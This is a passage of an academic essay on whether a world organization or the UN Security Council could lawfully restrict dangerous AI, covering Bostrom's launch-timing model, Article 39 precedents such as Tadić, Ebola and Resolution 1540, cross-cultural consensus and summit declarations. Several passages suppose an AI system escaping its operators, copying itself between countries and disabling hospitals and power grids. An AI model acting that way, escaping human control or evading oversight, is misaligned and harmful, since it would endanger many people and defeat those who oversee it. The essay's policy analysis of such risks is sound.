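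Much of the disagreement depends on predictions of how far superintelligence would extend people's lives through medicine. If it added only 20 years, risks up to about 33 per cent would be acceptable under Bostrom's formula. His simplest model also compares launching now with never launching. On its assumptions, about 5 per cent of people would die during a two-year wait. Waiting removes 9 percentage points of risk in the 1 in 10 case, so the delay would be better even by Bostrom's calculation. By the same calculation, it would be better to launch at once in the 1 in 1,000 case, where waiting removes less than a tenth of a percentage point.

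Values matter here as well, because Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even so, someone who entirely rejected the standpoint of Bostrom's paper could agree with its answer in the 1 in 10 case.

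### A test based on magnitude and irreversibility

The reply suggests a way to limit the mandate. The world organization could consider an AI activity only if it met two conditions:

1. **Magnitude:** the activity could kill or disempower people on a vast scale in many countries.
2. **Irreversibility:** once the harm had begun, nobody could stop it in time or restore what people had lost.

Meeting both conditions would not by itself justify a restriction, because even a one in a trillion chance of extinction would meet them. The organization could act only if the restriction were justified under almost any reasonable way of weighing the risk against the benefits, even using the lowest estimate of the risk and the highest estimate of the benefits that competent experts defend. Otherwise it would leave states to negotiate the decision.

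Irreversibility needs a careful definition, because the death of a patient waiting for a medicine is also irreversible. A government can recognize that a delay was a mistake and end it, but after an extinction nobody is left to correct anything. Koessler and her colleagues likewise recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. Setting a threshold for the magnitude of harm would still require a value judgment. States could agree on a figure in advance, such as 10 million deaths, so that officials would not have to choose one during a dispute.

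Under this test, the organization could clearly act against a group that is about to release a contagious pathogen designed with AI, or against a developer that keeps training a highly capable system after finding in its own tests that it can't stop the system. A chatbot's answers about religion never meet the magnitude condition. Job losses might be vast, but most don't meet the irreversibility condition, because governments can pay benefits, retrain workers and change the rules.

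The test leaves four kinds of case undecided. The two-year delay example meets both conditions, but the verdict depends on whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,500. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but experts may disagree about whether the model could help anyone kill on a vast scale. A long series of releases might add up to a grave danger even if no single release posed one, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to add up such risks. AI might also give a few companies or governments lasting power over everyone else so gradually that people disagree about whether anyone has been disempowered.

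Many important decisions could fall into these categories, because a developer that wants to proceed will usually find some expert who thinks the risk is small. Excluding estimates without good evidence would help, but somebody would have to judge the evidence. The stricter the organization is about acting only on shared values, the longer it may have to wait for proof of the danger, and if the harm is irreversible, that proof might come too late.

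## Whether an AI accident can be a "threat to the peace" in law

Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control and starts disabling power stations and hospitals in several countries. Nobody intended this, and no armed forces are involved. The Security Council could give binding orders only if it first found, under Article 39 of the Charter, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An accident is hardly aggression, and a breach of the peace normally means that fighting has broken out, so the Council would have to find a threat. The Charter does not define that term, so lawyers rely on a few court decisions and on what the Council has treated as a threat before.

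### How the Council makes a finding and who can review it

The best-known judicial account of a "threat to the peace" is in the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the tribunal was illegal because the Security Council, which had created it in 1993 under Chapter VII, had no power to set up a court. The appeals judges rejected his argument.

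According to the judges, the Council first determines whether one of the three situations in Article 39 exists, and then chooses how to respond. It can make recommendations, which states may ignore, or order measures under Articles 41 and 42, which they must carry out. The judges thought courts could assess aggression more easily than a threat to the peace, which they called "more of a political concept". The Council therefore has very wide discretion, but it must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter.

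The Security Council's choice of measures is nearly as wide. Tadić's lawyers pointed out that Article 41 mentions economic and diplomatic sanctions but not courts. The judges replied that the listed measures are only examples, and that the Council may order any suitable measure short of armed force. On that reasoning, the Council could order a government to close a data centre or hand over a company's safety tests.

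The judges also discussed provisional measures under Article 40, which they compared to a "holding operation" that keeps a situation from getting worse. A temporary pause in training an AI system would be a natural example. But provisional measures are not enforcement, so the judges considered them subject to Article 2(7), the rule against intervening in domestic matters. They also noted great controversy over whether such measures are binding. If the Council wanted to stop a training run against the host government's wishes, Article 41 would be safer.

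No court has the general task of reviewing the Council's decisions. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that it had no power of judicial review over UN bodies, but it considered objections to the relevant resolutions because its answer depended on them. The Tadić judges similarly said that they were not a constitutional court, but they examined whether the Council had created their tribunal lawfully, because they could not try anyone if it had not. They added that the Council's wide discretion leaves courts little room for review, except perhaps where a decision manifestly contradicts the Charter's purposes.

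An AI company could not sue the Council at the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there. The company might challenge its own government's order to close a data centre, and a national judge might then have to consider the Council's finding. But few judges would want to rule that a danger the Council had identified did not exist.

The Tadić decision doesn't settle whether an AI accident could be a threat to the peace. The judges declined to say exactly where the Council's discretion ends, because the war in the former Yugoslavia had begun long before the tribunal existed and Tadić no longer disputed that it was a threat.

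### Narrow and wide readings

On the narrow reading, peace means the absence of armed conflict between states, and a threat to the peace is a danger that one state will attack another. This fits the text of Article 39, which lists threats alongside breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, both of which involve force. It also fits the experience of the UN's founders, who had just lived through a world war. The narrow reading preserves the protection of domestic affairs in Article 2(7) as well. If any grave danger could be a threat to the peace, the Council could take up almost any national policy by describing it as dangerous.

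The Council abandoned the strict version of this reading long ago. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia cited civil wars that the Council had treated as threats to the peace, in the Congo in the early 1960s and later in Liberia and Somalia. It concluded that UN members generally accept that a war inside one country can qualify. Defenders of a narrow reading can still argue that a threat to the peace requires some prospect of armed violence between or within states.

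On the wide reading, a danger of mass death or social collapse counts as a threat to the peace, whatever its cause. Supporters can cite the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), a statement from the Council's first meeting at the level of heads of state and government, on 31 January that year. The members declared that the absence of war does not by itself ensure peace and security, and that sources of instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats.

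However, the members left these problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through "the appropriate bodies", rather than to the Council. By contrast, they called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and committed themselves to preventing the spread of technology related to research for such weapons. That commitment is broad enough to cover an AI model that helps people design a pathogen, but a presidential statement is not a binding decision under Chapter VII.

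The definition that Kofi Annan's panel proposed in December 2004 is also wide. As reprinted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it covers any event that causes mass death or worsens life chances, provided that the event also undermines states. CISAC's *A More Secure World* (2004), a summary by a Stanford research centre, lists the panel's six types of threat. One type combines poverty, infectious disease and environmental damage, and the others include war between states and weapons of mass destruction.

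The panel's definition does not require an attacker or intent, so an accident could meet it. But if an escaped AI system caused 100,000 deaths in hospitals while governments kept working normally, a lawyer could doubt that the accident had undermined any state, as the definition requires. The definition also has no legal force of its own, because a group of advisers cannot amend the Charter. The panel was defining threats to international security in general and did not claim that the Council could order sanctions against all of them.

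Habermas discusses the panel's definition in his longer manuscript and drew on the panel's work, but he didn't adopt so broad a mandate. In the published essay of 2005, he praises the proposed UN reforms as the result of "an intelligent analysis of mistakes" and sees them as continuing Kant's project. Yet he left epidemics to technical coordination, although the panel had just classed infectious disease as a security threat. His approval therefore doesn't show that he would have wanted the Council to deal with every danger that met the panel's definition.

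### What the Council did about weapons and disease

The Council adopted its first resolution on a health issue on 17 July 2000, according to the United Nations (2000). In *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (UN Security Council, 2000), it stressed that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council did not find that a threat to the peace existed, and it did not invoke Chapter VII. It asked for better training of peacekeepers in preventing infection and encouraged governments to offer their troops voluntary tests. It also emphasized the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council in addressing the disease.

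On 28 April 2004 the Council used much stronger powers against weapons of mass destruction. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), it affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" and acted under Chapter VII. It was especially concerned that non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, might obtain them. It required every state to:

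- refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use such weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess, transfer or use them, or to help others do so;
- set up domestic controls, including secure storage of dangerous materials, border checks and export controls.

The Council also created a committee of its fifteen members and called on states to send the committee a first report within six months. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the Council called proliferation a threat, as it had in its 1992 statement, and this finding allowed it to make binding rules.

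Resolution 1540, like resolution 1373 on terrorism three years earlier, imposed general duties on all states rather than responding to a particular war or country. SIPRI reports that at a meeting on 22 April 2004, most of the delegations that spoke agreed that the subject was important, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for other UN members. The Council nonetheless adopted the resolution by consensus six days later.

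Ebola is the closest precedent for an AI accident. On 18 September 2014, with cases in West Africa doubling every three weeks, the Security Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with 130 countries as co-sponsors, and the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) gives the full text. The outbreak involved no hostile intent, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the meeting that "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," but the resolution uses "determine," the verb in Article 39.

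However, the Council did not invoke Chapter VII or order anyone to act. It encouraged Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea to diagnose and isolate people with the disease, and urged other states to send medical help. The three governments had already asked for assistance, so the Council had no need to compel them. It might have had more reason to compel the countries that had closed their borders, but it only called on states to lift travel and border restrictions.

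The Council also left its reasons somewhat unclear. It based the finding on the extent of the outbreak, which supports the wide reading, but it had just warned that the disease might lead to unrest and a worse security situation. A defender of a narrower reading can say Ebola counted because it might cause violence. The difference between the two readings would matter little in a large AI catastrophe, since governments that had lost electricity, hospitals and communications would probably struggle to keep order.

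The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. In resolution 2532 of 1 July 2020, it considered the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This wording resembles Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, more than Article 39. The Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all the conflicts on its agenda, except operations against certain terrorist groups, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days.

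ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* concludes that the resolution was a recommendation rather than a binding decision. This is debatable, because a demand for a ceasefire looks like a provisional measure under Article 40. Either way, the Council wanted to stop the fighting so that aid could get through, and it imposed no rules for controlling the virus.

The Council used weaker words about COVID-19 than about the West African Ebola outbreak, although COVID-19 had killed many more people. The reason was partly political. Members took more than three months to agree on a text because the United States objected to any mention of the World Health Organization and China objected to language about states' transparency. An AI accident in one of these countries could produce a similar quarrel over blame.

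### The climate vote of December 2021

Niger and Ireland tried to extend the Council's work to climate change on 13 December 2021. Their draft resolution would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. Twelve members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed even though 113 states had co-sponsored it.

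Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that conflicts had complex causes and that the UN's climate convention was the right forum for climate change. According to The Wire, he also feared that the sponsors would eventually put any country on the Council's agenda "under the climate pretext", since climate change has effects everywhere.

India's ambassador, Tirumurti (2021), suggested in *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change* that rich countries were bringing the subject to the Council to evade their responsibilities in the proper forum. He objected to giving the task to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. China accepted that climate change could affect peace, but called the connection complex and preferred to consider it country by country. Before the vote, the three governments had warned that a resolution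 would "sow the seeds of discord" among UN members, according to Security Council Report (2021).

Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. Kenya voted for the draft climate resolution but did not co-sponsor it, because it saw serious risks in adopting such a text without broad agreement.

The failed vote does not prove that climate change falls outside Article 39. Twelve members supported the draft, and a veto doesn't change the meaning of the Charter. The vote does help predict the objections that a resolution on AI would face. India's complaint about representation applies equally to AI. The objection about the proper forum is weaker for AI, because climate change already had a nearly universal treaty and AI has nothing comparable. Russia's fear of a pretext also has less force if a resolution covers only the most capable systems,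 which few countries can build, but not if it covers every rented server.

### What is new about AI

The Council has dealt with dangers that nobody intended, private groups, and harms that had not yet happened. An AI accident could involve all three and begin inside a powerful state.

The Ebola resolution shows that the Council can find a threat without a hostile actor. But the Council gave no binding orders about Ebola, and resolution 1540, which did bind states, was aimed at people seeking weapons. A government that hosted a dangerous AI system could argue that, judging by its practice, the Council may express concern about accidents but not coerce anyone. A better reading is that the Council could have given binding orders about Ebola and chose not to. Article 41 does not require anyone to be at fault, and the Tadić judges left the choice of measures to the Council once it had found a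 threat.

Private ownership is less of a legal obstacle, because the Council can order a state to regulate companies in its territory. The wording of resolution 1540 would need to change, however, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities concerned. This definition fits a terrorist sect, but a company with a government licence could claim to have that authority. The Council would also need reliable information about the company's system. The Center on International Cooperation lists private companies and systems whose workings are hard to observe among the reasons the Council struggles with AI.

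A threat is partly about the future, so the Security Council does not have to wait for deaths. In 2004 it acted on the risk of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. But governments already knew what those weapons could do, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. No AI system has escaped and killed people on a vast scale, and experts disagree about how likely that is. The Charter sets no standard of proof, so the Council may act on a disputed forecast, but other governments would have more reason to question its finding.

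The difficulty is greatest before an accident. The Council could point to a growing danger, as it did with Ebola, if a model were already copying itself between countries and shutting down hospitals. But to act when a company was only about to train such a model, the Council would have to rely on tests and predictions that the company might dispute.

In the Ebola case, the danger was in three poor countries that wanted help, whereas most companies that develop frontier AI are in the United States and China, which can both veto a finding. Article 25 of the Charter obliges every UN member, including these two, to carry out the Council's decisions. But none of the resolutions discussed here named a permanent member as the source of a threat. One advantage of a general rule like resolution 1540 is that it doesn't have to name anyone.

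### A resolution on AI modelled on 1540

Some leaders already want the Council to make rules. In September 2025 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged it to "govern the age of AI" as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping, the United Nations reported. A hypothetical resolution modelled on 1540 could affirm that AI systems capable of causing mass death across borders constitute a threat to international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council would then decide that every state must:

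1. give no support to anyone who tries to use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction;
2. forbid companies and individuals in its territory to train or run AI systems above a set level of capability unless they can show that they can stop them;
3. keep account of large data centres, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and control their export;
4. report to a committee of the Council within six months on what it has done.

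Suppose a company in Brazil planned to train a system above that level. Brazil would have to pass a suitable law, check the company's tests and stop the training if those tests failed. The Council would not give the company instructions, so national governments would keep more control than they would under a world regulator, although Brazil could no longer choose to have no law.

If Brazil did nothing, the Council would have to take another decision before sanctions could follow. The same is true under resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council said only that it would monitor progress and take further decisions if required. The Council could also copy two provisions of that resolution that would matter to poorer countries. In them, it affirmed that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in technology, and invited states to help those that lacked the means to carry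 out their duties.

The standards behind Resolution 1540 would be the hardest part to copy for AI. The resolution required "appropriate effective" controls without describing them in detail. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and guidance from the IAEA already existed, and the Security Council defined the materials and technology to control by referring to treaties, other arrangements and national lists. No comparable treaty specifies when an AI system is too capable or what proof of control is enough. The Council would have to set these standards itself, wait for states to negotiate them, or let each state choose its own. The last option would let a lenient government comply formally while changing very little.

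The precedents best support action against AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The Council has already found that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to the peace, and has bound states to act against people who seek them. Some AI models may fall under resolution 1540 as it stands, because its definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design such weapons and is on a national control list. A government that put a model on its list for that reason would have to control the model. A new resolution could extend this duty to governments that had not listed it.

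Destabilization between powers fits even the narrow reading of Article 39 when it creates a real danger of war. If a nuclear-armed state were preparing to bomb a rival's data centres, the Council could find a threat to the peace without relying on the Ebola precedent. But the hypothetical resolution would do little to help, because it regulates companies and private groups, and this danger comes from governments. In 1992 Council members called on states to avoid "excessive and destabilizing accumulations and transfers of arms", but they did not set binding limits. Article 26 of the Charter requires the Council to prepare plans for regulating armaments and submit them to UN members, which suggests that the drafters expected states to agree to such limits.

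For loss of control, the second duty in the list matters most, but it has the least support in past practice. The Ebola resolution supports finding a threat without hostile intent, and resolution 1540 supports binding every state to prevent a future harm. The Council has not combined the two in any of these resolutions, but nothing in the Charter or the Tadić decision forbids it. An AI accident can therefore be a threat to the peace in law, at least if it is severe enough to endanger many people or the stability of states. The case for finding a threat is strong once an escaped system is causing such harm, and weaker for a training run whose danger experts dispute. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which killed nobody and exposed five datasets, fell far short of the dangers the Council called threats in 2004 and 2014.

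## Whether diverse peoples agree on preventing AI catastrophe

Habermas lets the world organization enforce only duties that people in every culture already recognize. Declarations, votes and surveys give some evidence of whether preventing AI catastrophe is such a duty. But two governments may sign the same text because they share a moral conviction, because the deal suits each of them for now, or because the wording is vague enough for both to accept.

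### Kinds of agreement

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens disagree about God and the good life. His answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same basic principles, each for their own moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 endorsed religious freedom because of a human dignity known through God's word and through reason. An atheist can support the same freedom without appealing to God.

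Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasts such a consensus with a modus vivendi. His typical example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between rival states that each keeps because it would not benefit from breaking it. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could tolerate each other only on such terms. Both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant. Rawls's test is therefore whether people still support a principle after the balance of power has shifted in their favour.

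In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls looks for a thinner agreement between societies. He imagines representatives choosing principles without knowing how large or powerful their own people are. Liberal democracies agree first, and "decent" peoples then agree to the same principles. A decent people may be undemocratic and favour one religion, but it does not attack other peoples, consults its population and respects a short list of human rights. The list includes security, subsistence and protection from genocide, but not the right to vote. The principles require peoples to keep treaties, fight only in self-defence, honour human rights and help societies too poor to govern themselves decently.

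None of these principles mentions dangerous technology. But representatives who did not know whether their people would own any AI laboratories would have good reason to stop any people from risking the survival of others. They would also want the medicines that AI might produce, so Rawls's method does not determine how much risk they should accept.

Kreide objects in *Preventing Military Humanitarian Intervention* that this agreement leaves out individuals. She argues that representatives speak for peoples as if each had a single outlook, and that the standard of legitimacy is lowered to suit undemocratic governments. Her objection is a reason to look at surveys as well as declarations, since a government can sign a declaration its citizens have never heard of.

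In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a more modest kind of agreement, which he calls incompletely theorized, in which people settle a question without settling the theory behind it. People who want to protect an endangered species for its own sake can support the same law as people who want to protect it because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein is more interested in this kind of agreement, while Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particulars.

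Sunstein also recognizes agreements that leave the particulars open. Legislators may all vote for a regulator that ensures "a margin of safety" because they have not said how wide the margin should be. The people who later have to decide the particulars may not have taken part in the agreement.

| Agreement | What the parties share | What would be evidence of it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus, within a society or between peoples | A principle that each supports on its own moral grounds | Governments keep to a limit on AI after they become strong enough to ignore it |
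| Modus vivendi | An interest in keeping a bargain for now | Governments keep to a limit while rivals can match or punish them, and drop it once they are ahead |
| Incompletely theorized agreement on particulars | A verdict on a specific case or rule | Governments with different outlooks name the same activities as forbidden |
| Form of words | A text | Governments sign it and then disagree about most cases it might cover |

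### Reasons from different traditions

An overlapping consensus on AI catastrophe would require several moral traditions to support the duty to prevent it, each for its own reasons. The Vatican comes close to stating such a duty in *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 note on AI. There it grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his image. It also takes seriously some researchers' fear that AI weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity.

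A Muslim jurist could argue for preventing AI catastrophe from the Qur'an (5:32), which compares the unjust killing of one person to the killing of all mankind, and from the legal maxim that forbids both harming others and returning harm for harm. Al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, counted the preservation of life among the basic purposes of Islamic law. Muslim and Jewish leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement backed by the Vatican, though it deals with matters such as transparency and fairness rather than catastrophe.

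Confucians have no central authority to issue a statement about AI, but they can draw on the philosopher Mencius. He observed that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to win the parents' favour. He also held rulers responsible for their people's welfare, so a Confucian could say that a ruler who let a company endanger the people had failed in his duty.

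Secular lawyers can appeal to the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in General Comment 36 (2018) that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private persons and companies.

These arguments show that people could accept the duty for different reasons, but not that most believers accept it. They also give clearer guidance on killing than on risk. Catholics who want to protect life can disagree with one another about a training run that might lead to a cure for cancer but has a small chance of ending in disaster, and so can Confucians.

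### What governments have signed

Governments came closest to a common statement on catastrophe in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It covers misuse and problems of control, and it calls many of the risks inherently international. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported it, including the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Brazil and Nigeria, but not Russia. Such different countries would probably not have agreed if the warning had depended on one religion or political system.

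The governments promised little beyond studying the risks together and developing policies that might differ according to "national circumstances". The declaration does not list any actions that developers must never take.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers were more specific than the leaders at Bletchley. They described models that might evade human oversight or help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

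About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. American Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not address national security enough. Given these reasons, a refusal to sign does not by itself show that a government dismisses the danger.

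The February 2026 summit in New Delhi attracted the most support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations endorsing its declaration. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the European Union. The United States, China and the United Kingdom endorsed it. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that Russia did too, and that the declaration strongly emphasizes national sovereignty.

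But the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, and most of the others concerned the benefits of AI, such as economic growth, scientific discovery and wider access. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". The number of supporters had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but catastrophe was no longer the main subject.

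General Assembly resolutions are also weak evidence of agreement on preventing AI catastrophe. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. The American text excluded military uses. Later that year a large majority voted for a resolution on applying international law to military AI, which a government can favour without believing that AI might escape human control.

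Officials now speak more freely of extreme danger. Before the Assembly's September 2026 session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation. SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026) reports that delegations at the Council's November debate stressed that people must oversee the development and use of technology.

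The speakers differed on what they meant by oversight. Vietnam's representative, Nguyen Hai Luu, asked for human control, especially where AI affects the use of force and human life. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said nobody wanted the film *Terminator* to come true, according to the news site Mixnews. He wanted developers to test models before releasing them to the public, independent experts to evaluate them, and governments to share information about incidents.

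### More specific agreements

Scientists have gone further than governments in saying what they would forbid. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" for AI systems. Under these rules, no system could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

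In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. People joined both groups because they were worried, so the groups are not evidence of how widespread the worry is. But they do show that people from rival countries can agree on particular prohibitions without first agreeing on a theory of ethics.

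The narrow agreements that Amodei proposed to the Council, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, take a similar approach. A devout government might accept the ban because it believes God forbids murder, and a cynical one because a contagious disease could kill its own soldiers.

The ban would add little to governments' existing legal obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, which include nearly every state, to develop such weapons by any means. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, helped by the absence of any inspection system. Without the verification systems that Amodei also proposed, governments could secretly violate a new ban too.

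### What the public thinks

Surveys show widespread unease about AI, but most cover milder concerns than catastrophe. In 2025 the US-based Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. These answers do not distinguish people who fear losing their jobs from people who fear extinction.

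Support for regulating AI is stronger. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 per cent of about 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries thought that AI needed regulation. People who want regulation do not necessarily want a world regulator. When Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

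A survey closer to the subject covered only Americans. The polling company YouGov carried it out for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and another advocacy group. NTI reports that 85 per cent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce the risks of AI. Nearly 80 per cent also thought that working with China against catastrophic threats was in the interest of American security, but that question combined AI with nuclear risks and bioterrorism. The voters might also have answered differently if the questions had mentioned slower growth or Chinese inspectors in American laboratories.

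### Dissent about facts, values and priorities

People who dismiss the danger mostly disagree about facts. When Yann LeCun expressed doubts to the Council in 2024, he cited a lack of evidence and did not suggest that extinction would be acceptable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would presumably change their minds if AI agents began taking over power grids.

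Such disagreements can nonetheless last a long time. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The typical sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 at about 0.1 per cent, and the typical worried participant put it at 20 per cent or more. Neither group moved far towards the other. People who share a duty to prevent disasters will still disagree about what it requires when some think the risk is 200 times as large as others do.

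A few people disagree about ultimate values. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of fearing it. Someone who thinks intelligence matters more than the species that carries it might not regard a world run by machines as a catastrophe, and more evidence about how likely such a world is would not change that view.

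People who welcome AI successors can still support preventing AI catastrophe. They can oppose killing anyone to make way for those successors, and they have reason to fear a system that would wipe out humanity and then do nothing they considered valuable. Only someone who would accept mass killing for the sake of better successors rejects the duty to prevent such a catastrophe.

Rawls does not require everyone to join an overlapping consensus. He thought that people who reject toleration do little harm to it as long as they are a small minority and likely to remain one. Those who welcome AI successors are surely few. But some people who reject human priority may work in the laboratories that build frontier AI, where a small group could have influence far out of proportion to its size.

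Many governments accept that the danger is real but rank other dangers higher. India criticized the denial of technology to others in its November 2026 speech to the Council, but it also said that the risks of AI "are real, and we must address them without any hesitation", according to ETV Bharat. A health minister whose hospitals lack doctors can fear an escaped AI system and still think it more urgent to get AI that reads X-rays.

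The American government's position reflects both its priorities and its view of the facts. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, so he might reject a limit even on a system he considered dangerous. His officials also doubt the danger, so they see little risk in refusing a limit. If the evidence changed their minds, they would still fear losing to China and would probably accept only a limit that China also observed.

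Governments can bargain over differences in priorities more easily than over differences in values. Rich countries could offer chips, training and access to medical AI in return for support for common limits. In Habermas's scheme, governments would negotiate that deal at the transnational level.

### How deep the agreement goes

There is probably an overlapping consensus on the duty not to deliberately kill vast numbers of civilians. People in very different traditions condemn such killing, and using AI to design a pathogen for it would not make it more acceptable to them. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can violate this duty, but Soviet leaders hid the programme instead of defending it, evidently expecting others to condemn it.

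The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a modus vivendi. Each government gains from early warning of the other's accidents, and either might stop sharing information if it were far enough ahead to feel safe. Such a bargain may become a shared principle. Rawls thought that religious toleration began as a modus vivendi and that people later came to value it for its own sake. But that change took generations, and AI has developed much faster.

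Agreement on preventing loss of control is still mostly limited to general statements. Governments as different as China's and Latvia's say that people must remain in control of AI, but they have not agreed on what control requires or on any system that they would stop. The United States supported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but two years later its representative told the Council that existential risks were an ideological fixation. This reversal followed a change of president rather than any large change in American power, which shows that the country's rival political camps do not yet share the principle.

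Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. Courts then spend decades working out what the phrases mean. If officials of a world security body received only the phrase "human control", they would likewise have to work out its meaning, and so make the open political choices that Habermas would not let them make.

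Diverse peoples would also lack an agreed way to decide whether AI threatens catastrophe. Rawls calls an agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence for applying them. He wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. Scientists disagree about forecasts of a loss of control over AI, so a government that rejects one may still accept the duty to prevent catastrophe.

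Governments could avoid part of this difficulty by agreeing on specific cases. For instance, they might declare that a developer must stop training a system that fails its own shutdown tests, even if they disagree about the probability of extinction or why human life matters. The declaration would matter most if the United States and China signed it, because they would be limiting their own companies.

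## Disinformation and election interference as boundary cases

In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about his king's conversation with the French ambassador so that it read like an exchange of insults. He gave it to the newspapers, and France declared war within a week. Misleading words can threaten peace, and AI now lets almost anyone forge a political leader's voice or flood a country with invented news.

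But most political lies don't start wars. An official with the power to suppress them has to decide which claims about politics are false, or which ways of winning votes are unfair, and Habermas didn't want the world organization to make such judgements. Five cases, from a forged military order to ordinary campaigning, help to show where the mandate ends. In each, it matters who is harmed, whether the harm crosses borders, and whether a judge could decide the case without ruling on anyone's political opinions.

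### A forged order in a nuclear crisis

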